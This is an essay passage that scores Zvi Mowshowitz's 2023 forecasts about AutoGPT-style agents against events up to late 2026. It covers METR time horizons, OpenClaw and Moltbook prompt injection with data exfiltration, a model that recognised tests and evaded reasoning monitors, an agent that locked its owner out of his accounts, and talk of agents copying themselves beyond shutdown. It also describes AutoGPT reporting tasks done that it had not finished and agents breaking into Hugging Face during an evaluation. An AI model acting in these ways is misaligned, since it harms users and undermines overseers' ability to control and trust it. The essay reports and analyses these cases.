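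His two positions are compatible. *AI #5* was about whether anyone should give models agency, and the later posts were about what to hope for once people had done it. But he never revisited the Microsoft researchers' work. By his new argument, it might be useful as long as they did it early, and anyone building an agent could use the same excuse.

One reader on LessWrong disputed the first premise. Mowshowitz had written that "we've checked with actual humans" about not building agents, and the reader replied that the only evidence for this was AutoGPT itself. Nobody had campaigned against such programs, or even for OpenAI to withdraw its plug-ins. The objection is fair, because GPT-4 was available only through OpenAI and its partners, so a few companies could have tried to forbid this use of the strongest model. I still think Mowshowitz was right about the longer run, since 105 lines of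 code are hard to suppress and weaker models were already circulating freely.

The third premise is shakier, because a warning is useful only if people take it as one. One commenter complained that ChaosGPT had taught everyone to tell an AI to hurt people and then laugh when it failed. Another said that watching ChaosGPT meander around its goal had made them less worried about GPT-4 and its successors. Mowshowitz predicted in the same post that when testers found something alarming in a future model, its developers would probably change their standards and release it anyway. If so, they would miss the chances to correct mistakes. OpenAI did better than that in September 2026, when it halted some work after an accident, so his prediction, which would undermine his own argument, was perhaps too pessimistic.

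He did suggest a partial remedy. The software entrepreneur Amjad Masad had proposed that the ultimate test of an agent was whether it could make money. Mowshowitz asked whether anyone would commit in advance to worrying if an agent made money by itself, at scale and after costs, and told those who wouldn't to name something else that would worry them. This is a good idea because people find it harder to dismiss a warning sign they have described beforehand.

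Early tinkering also speeds up the development of more capable agents. *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* called easy agents "terrible news for capabilities", and its commenters pointed to the hackers and investors already looking for improvements. Another LessWrong reader pointed out that many goals have measurable results, so a developer could let agents attempt them and train the next model on the successful attempts. Developers later did much the same on a large scale. Mowshowitz's argument holds only if early tinkering teaches people about danger faster than it makes agents dangerous, and he gave no reason to expect that.

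Some of the lessons may not carry over to agents built on other models. A commenter noted that OpenAI could stop an AutoGPT-like agent by cutting off its access to the model, which would be impossible if the agent ran on an open model that anyone could copy. Someone else told one of these programs to make paperclips, the stock example of a harmless goal that ends in catastrophe, and it started researching AI safety instead. That might reassure a user who did not realise that the good behaviour came from GPT-4's training and would disappear with a different model.

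The overhang argument is strongest for ordinary harms. A user who loses a little money to a looping program, or to a prompt injection in an email, learns something that applies directly to better agents. The argument is weaker for existential risk, where the danger comes from an agent that succeeds at what it tries and may have reason to hide what it is doing.

### Letting an agent loose in a game

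Mowshowitz wanted people to run experiments at every stage to find out how much damage agents could do, rather than wait for accidents. He liked the economist Alex Tabarrok's suggestion to put an AI character in a game and see if it took over the world.

His version would use a multiplayer online game. The experimenters would give an AutoGPT-like agent a way to learn the game and a goal such as collecting as much gold as possible. They would not tell it to take over, since that would be cheating, but taking over would be the best way to reach the goal. The agent would also need some route to power beyond one strong character. In Eve Online, for instance, players can buy accounts with the game's currency, so a profitable agent could keep buying more until it had filled the world, perhaps shutting out the other players. Or it might win control of other AI characters by talking to them.

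The agent might also try to persuade the human players, and he saw a danger in the test itself. An agent that could take over a game by manipulating people could also manipulate people outside the game. He did not worry about this with the models of 2023.

"Generative Agents", published that same week by researchers at Stanford and Google, filled a small virtual town with 25 characters run by a language model. As Mowshowitz described it, each character began with an identity, relationships and a rough plan for the day. The characters could talk, remember what they had seen, reflect on it and make plans, and over several simulated days they developed complex, unscripted interactions. He admired the study as a foundation. But as far as he could tell, it included no economy, long-term goals or anything else that would push a character to gather resources or power, so the characters' good behaviour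 is weak evidence of how an agent would act if it had a reason to seek power. His own test would supply that reason, but if an agent then took over, critics could object that the game was built to reward takeovers.

### Sarah Constantin's case that these were not agents

All this assumes that programs like AutoGPT are on the way to being dangerous agents. Sarah Constantin, who writes about science and technology, disagreed in *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer* (2023). She accepted that a powerful AI with goals of its own would threaten human existence and be very hard to stop, but she argued that nobody knew how to build one. She did not expect one in the 2020s or, probably, the 2030s.

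She thought current models lacked two things. One was a causal model of the world, which an agent needs to predict what its actions will do. Knowing which events tend to occur together isn't enough, because trees sway when the wind blows, but shaking a tree doesn't make wind. The other was a goal that survives a change of ontology, the set of concepts an agent uses to describe the world. A person who wants to protect a forest still wants to after learning to think of it as an ecosystem instead of a collection of trees, but a chess engine trained on one notation for positions generally can't play from another.

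Mowshowitz called her essay excellent and wished it had convinced him. He agreed that AutoGPT lacked robust goals and that this might be a fatal weakness. But he expected scaffolding to provide goals at least as robust as those of humans once "the whole internet" had tinkered for years. He also expected models to develop a grasp of causality as they improved, without anyone aiming for it, because he could not see how anything could have a working model of the world without one.

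That last reply was too quick, because a system that only watches can predict a great deal without learning what its own interventions would do. *General agents need world models* (Richens, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives him better support. It proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of how its environment responds to its actions. A sufficiently general agent would therefore have much of what Constantin thought was missing, though the proof does not show that training on text will produce such an agent.

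They disagreed most sharply about the financial incentives to solve these problems. Constantin thought them fairly weak, and that any breakthrough would have to come from rare dreamers willing to work for years without recognition. Mowshowitz was "confident she is wrong". He thought a real agent would be more useful than anything else in the world, and that people would try to build it even if it was likely to kill them.

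Constantin later gave up this view completely, writing in *Rethinking AI* that she no longer stood by her original post and had "seriously underrated the AI industry". For example, she had assumed that nobody would pay to develop AI-trained robots, but investors then put $675 million into one robotics company. She now expected the industry to build true minds eventually. She still thought agency was special in some way she did not fully understand, and that the models of the time lacked it.

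The agents of 2026 often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. This is strong evidence against the idea that language models could never pursue a goal through a long task. It is weaker evidence for Mowshowitz's view of scaffolding, because much of the improvement came from training better models rather than from building better scaffolding around the old ones. It also doesn't settle Constantin's point about ontology. In a typical software job, the user states the goal in words and the agent can check its work with tests, so it rarely has to work out what its goal means after discovering that its whole picture of the world was wrong.

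Watching agents more closely may not settle the remaining question either. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes problems with defining goals by a system's behaviour and with looking for them in its internal workings. Constantin's doubt about "real" agency could therefore persist even after agents have had a good deal of success. Her forecast about dangerous agents is easier to check, but the part she was more confident about, which covers the 2020s, still has three years left, and the rest extends to the end of the 2030s.

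## Which of his predictions about agents held up?

Mowshowitz ended *On AutoGPT* (13 April 2023) with a list of his own forecasts, headed "What To Expect Next". He warned that this is where a writer "gets into trouble and looks like an idiot", and he expected to change his mind about a lot of the list, probably by the end of May. He appears never to have scored the forecasts.

He gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate how well calibrated he was, and he dated only a few of his forecasts. In the table below, a forecast has *held* if it came true by December 2026. It has *held but late* if it came true after the date or generation of models he had tied it to. It has *failed* if its deadline passed without the event, and it is *too vague to score* if fair-minded readers could disagree about what would count. These rules are generous to him because a forecast without a date can never count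 as failed.

| Forecast of April 2023 | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT and similar programs would stay severely limited in the short term | Held | They got stuck in loops and gave unreliable results |
| The best agents would do bounded tasks and often need human help | Held | In 2026 people at OpenAI still chose the work and stepped in on many of the longer tasks |
| Microsoft's and Google's office assistants would overshadow agents for a while | Too vague to score | He gave no measure of impact and no end date |
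| Economic effects would begin with a GPT-4.5-class model, or in about a year | Held but late | Coding agents took off during 2025 |
| Users would ask a chatbot for something and it would start an agent | Held | ChatGPT gained an agent mode in July 2025 |
| GPT-5-level models would make agents much more robust | Held | GPT-5 managed software tasks that take a person about two hours, roughly half the time |
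| Economic pressure would give agents more and more authority | Held | Researchers hand agents increasingly complex work, and many people gave OpenClaw their passwords |
| Prompt injection would be a major problem | Held | In one test of OpenClaw, 91% of injection attacks succeeded |
| People would lose growing sums of money, and some system would spread widely when it shouldn't have | Held | OpenClaw, and more doubtfully the Binance theft |
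| Testers would find alarming things in GPT-5-level models, and developers would release them anyway | Held but late | The clearest cases come from 2026 |
| By the end of 2023, agents would be loose on the internet with no way to shut them down | Failed | In early 2026 Mowshowitz still described this as close |
| Popular worlds of AI characters would appear within a year, and virtual reality would grow through them | Failed | Early versions appeared on time, but the hits did not |

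The forecasts with dates did worst. Each of the three came true late or not at all.

### When agents began to work

Mowshowitz was right about AutoGPT itself. *From AutoGPT to OpenClaw*, a blogger's retrospective, describes how the excitement faded once the agents proved unreliable. In *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once*, the AI critic Gary Marcus writes that AutoGPT tended to report finishing tasks it had not finished. Its developers later built a platform where users assemble agents from ready-made blocks. This is close to Mowshowitz's prediction that successful agents would be "less universal, less auto, and more bounded" and would mostly use tricks that people already knew they could handle.

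People have also remained involved in the work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged the results. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes several agents taking on "bounded pieces of the workload" around each researcher. According to The Rundown AI, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to intervene, and OpenAI left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of its success charts.

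The forecast about office assistants is harder to judge. Microsoft began selling its Copilot for Word, Excel and other Office apps to large businesses in November 2023. Copilot overshadowed independent agents then, but they still did so little that almost any working product would have.

Mowshowitz guessed that agents would start to matter economically once they could run on a GPT-4.5-class model or, if that took a long time, in about a year. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the same week Anthropic first offered Claude Code, an agent that writes software. This timing makes his guess look a little more accurate than it was, because Claude Code ran on Anthropic's own models. His fallback date, April 2024, was about ten months too early.

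The prediction was closer to twenty months too early if the take-off began with the agents of late 2025. In January 2026 Willison wrote that the previous two months' advances in coding agents had made him certain that things would change significantly. Later that month Willison (2026) tried a basic web browser that one engineer and one agent had built in three days, in 20,000 lines of code. He had expected such a project to take elaborate teams of agents and millions of lines.

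Mowshowitz expected agents to be good at working through lists of options, at multi-step tasks of medium complexity, and at customer service. He did not include programming, which suits an agent better than most work does because the agent can run its code, see the error and try something else. AutoGPT was bad at recovering from errors this way.

The omission matters because AI companies use coding agents to build better AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment of Anthropic by METR, the evaluation group that grew out of ARC's team. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (uncertainty range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). It thought that AI's contribution to AI research probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz commented that this had obviously been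 happening and that "We are running out of time", though his 2023 list had not mentioned AI speeding up AI research.

### How much more robust?

Mowshowitz forecast that agents built on GPT-5-level models would be "much more robust, and a lot scarier". METR measures agents' ability mainly by their time horizon. It pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take, then gives the same tasks to an agent and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. The human time is a measure of how hard a task is, and an agent usually finishes much faster than the person did.

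METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had found that horizons doubled about every seven months over six years. Extrapolating that trend back from GPT-5 gives a horizon of roughly eight minutes for the GPT-4 of March 2023, which is about right for a model that often lost track of its task in AutoGPT.

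An agent's 50% horizon describes its average success on tasks of that length, and its chances on individual tasks can vary. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again therefore helps with only some of its failures.

Progress then got faster. In January, when the longest horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, Cotra predicted that the best would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and scored about twelve. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take that number literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has too few very long tasks to separate the best models, and it warns that measurements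 above 16 hours are unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. Mowshowitz correctly forecast that whoever was doing ARC's evaluations by then would "not have a trivial job".

These figures may exaggerate what agents can do in ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results a computer can score, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from such benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of agents. For September 2026, the projected task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time was 26.7 hours. Naam calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times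 Google's, which puts the internal figures at about twelve and nine minutes.

The gap is real, but the 80% threshold makes it look larger than it would at 50%. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), agents given research tasks in October that would take a person two to four hours completed an estimated 46% of them without help, up from 23% in March. So OpenAI's internal 50% horizon is probably closer to two hours than to twelve minutes. If more than a fifth of the longer tasks are impossible or badly described, no agent can reach 80% on them. Naam lists impossible tasks among critics' objections.

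OpenAI also found that success rates varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Mowshowitz had expected a growing split between areas where people could trust agents and areas where they couldn't. Even by Naam's figures, agents have become far more useful than AutoGPT was. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which nobody would have kept spending on AutoGPT.

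### OpenClaw and the careless user

Mowshowitz wrote that anyone who gave an agent free internet access, or let it read their emails, without taking prompt injection seriously would probably regret it. He also expected at least one of the incidents to involve a system that was widely used when it really shouldn't have been. OpenClaw, a free, open-source personal assistant, fits both forecasts. It began as a user's modification of Claude Code, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, Willison (2026) reported that it had more than 114,000 GitHub stars after two months, and named it his pick for the software "most likely to result in a Challenger disaster", a reference to the space shuttle that exploded in 1986 after managers ignored safety warnings.

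Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* explains the danger with Willison's phrase "the lethal trifecta". OpenClaw has access to its user's private data, reads material from strangers and can send messages out, so a successful prompt injection can make it send the user's data to an attacker. Any one of these abilities is much safer without the other two, but an assistant with only one of them would not be very useful. The security researcher Nathan Hamiel told Marcus that OpenClaw was "basically just AutoGPT with more access and worse consequences."

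Mowshowitz's early 2026 post *Welcome to Moltbook* covered a social network where OpenClaw agents talked to one another. He quoted a test by Lucas Valbuena in which 91% of injection attacks on OpenClaw succeeded, and advised people never to connect an agent to Moltbook if it had access to information worth stealing. He compared the likely victims to people who mount a bazooka on a robot vacuum cleaner and then go on holiday. He was still glad Moltbook was happening, for much the same reason he had welcomed AutoGPT.

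Much of the trouble around OpenClaw involved older kinds of attack, though. Transformer's *Moltbook isn't an AI zoo. It's an unsecured AI biolab* describes an add-on marketplace that reportedly contained hundreds of malicious add-ons, many posing as cryptocurrency trading tools. One reached the marketplace's front page and, according to Fortune (2026), tricked users into pasting a command that downloaded programs to steal data or crypto wallets. The attacker had to fool only the user, not the agent. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported an even simpler failure, which was that Moltbook had left its database open. Prompt injection was clearly a major weakness, but these cases are better evidence for his forecast about carelessness.

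He also predicted that people would burn money in "ascending orders of magnitudes", and said he would laugh if it was crypto. The largest loss that might fit this prediction is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, which the FBI blamed on North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). Binance's investigation described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of Binance's own AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the theft shows that an AI tool can become a way into a company, but most of the $6.3 billion loss can't fairly be blamed on agents.

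### Alarming tests, then a release

Mowshowitz's forecast about testers and developers has come true in part. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had indeed jumped. The same month, Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that it was releasing a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

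Events happened in the order he predicted, but the safeguards were more substantial than his scare quotes around "putting in safeguards" implied. Anthropic held the strongest version back for two months, and FAR.AI's later estimate of the cost of jailbreaking Fable 5 suggests that the protection had some strength.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra fits his predictions better. Mowshowitz quoted its system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). The model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI released the model despite these findings, which make its other safety results harder to trust because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

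It is harder to tell whether OpenAI changed its standards after the fact. Few people in April 2023 had written down which findings should stop a release, so there is no agreed standard to compare with. Mowshowitz had asked in the same post for people to commit to such triggers in advance, and they would have been useful here.

### What failed to arrive

His least accurate prediction was that agents no human could control or shut down would be "set loose" on the internet by the end of 2023. OpenAI could cut off any agent that ran on GPT-4, and the open models of the time were too weak to keep an agent going.

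More than two years after the deadline, Mowshowitz still described something like this as close. *Welcome to Moltbook* retells how an OpenClaw agent, told by its owner to save the environment, filled Moltbook with messages urging other agents to save water by writing less. It reportedly locked the owner out of his accounts until a friend unplugged the small computer it ran on. Mowshowitz guessed that the episode was a joke that got out of hand, but added that "we are not far from the point" where such an agent would copy itself to the cloud before anyone could unplug it. A reader replied that escape was already trivial, since an agent could copy its instruction files to a new server and open its own account with an AI company. But that company could close the account, so even this agent would not have been beyond human control. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning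 and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) describes how OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026.

He was also much too optimistic about games. He expected early worlds of AI characters within a few months, a popular and enjoyable one within the year, and many more in 2024, with uses ranging from classrooms to adult entertainment. The early versions came on schedule. In August 2023, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz released AI Town, an open-source kit for building a small town of such characters. But none became a hit, and such worlds did not become the best-known use of virtual reality. He seems to have assumed that because the Stanford and Google researchers' town was fascinating to read about, people would want to spend their free time in one.

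Mowshowitz had hoped that popular worlds of AI characters would show how readily agents seek power. Moltbook, a message board that opened in January 2026, was probably the nearest thing to one. He found most of it boring. By the time he looked, about a third of its messages were duplicates and cryptocurrency promoters had taken over the top posts.
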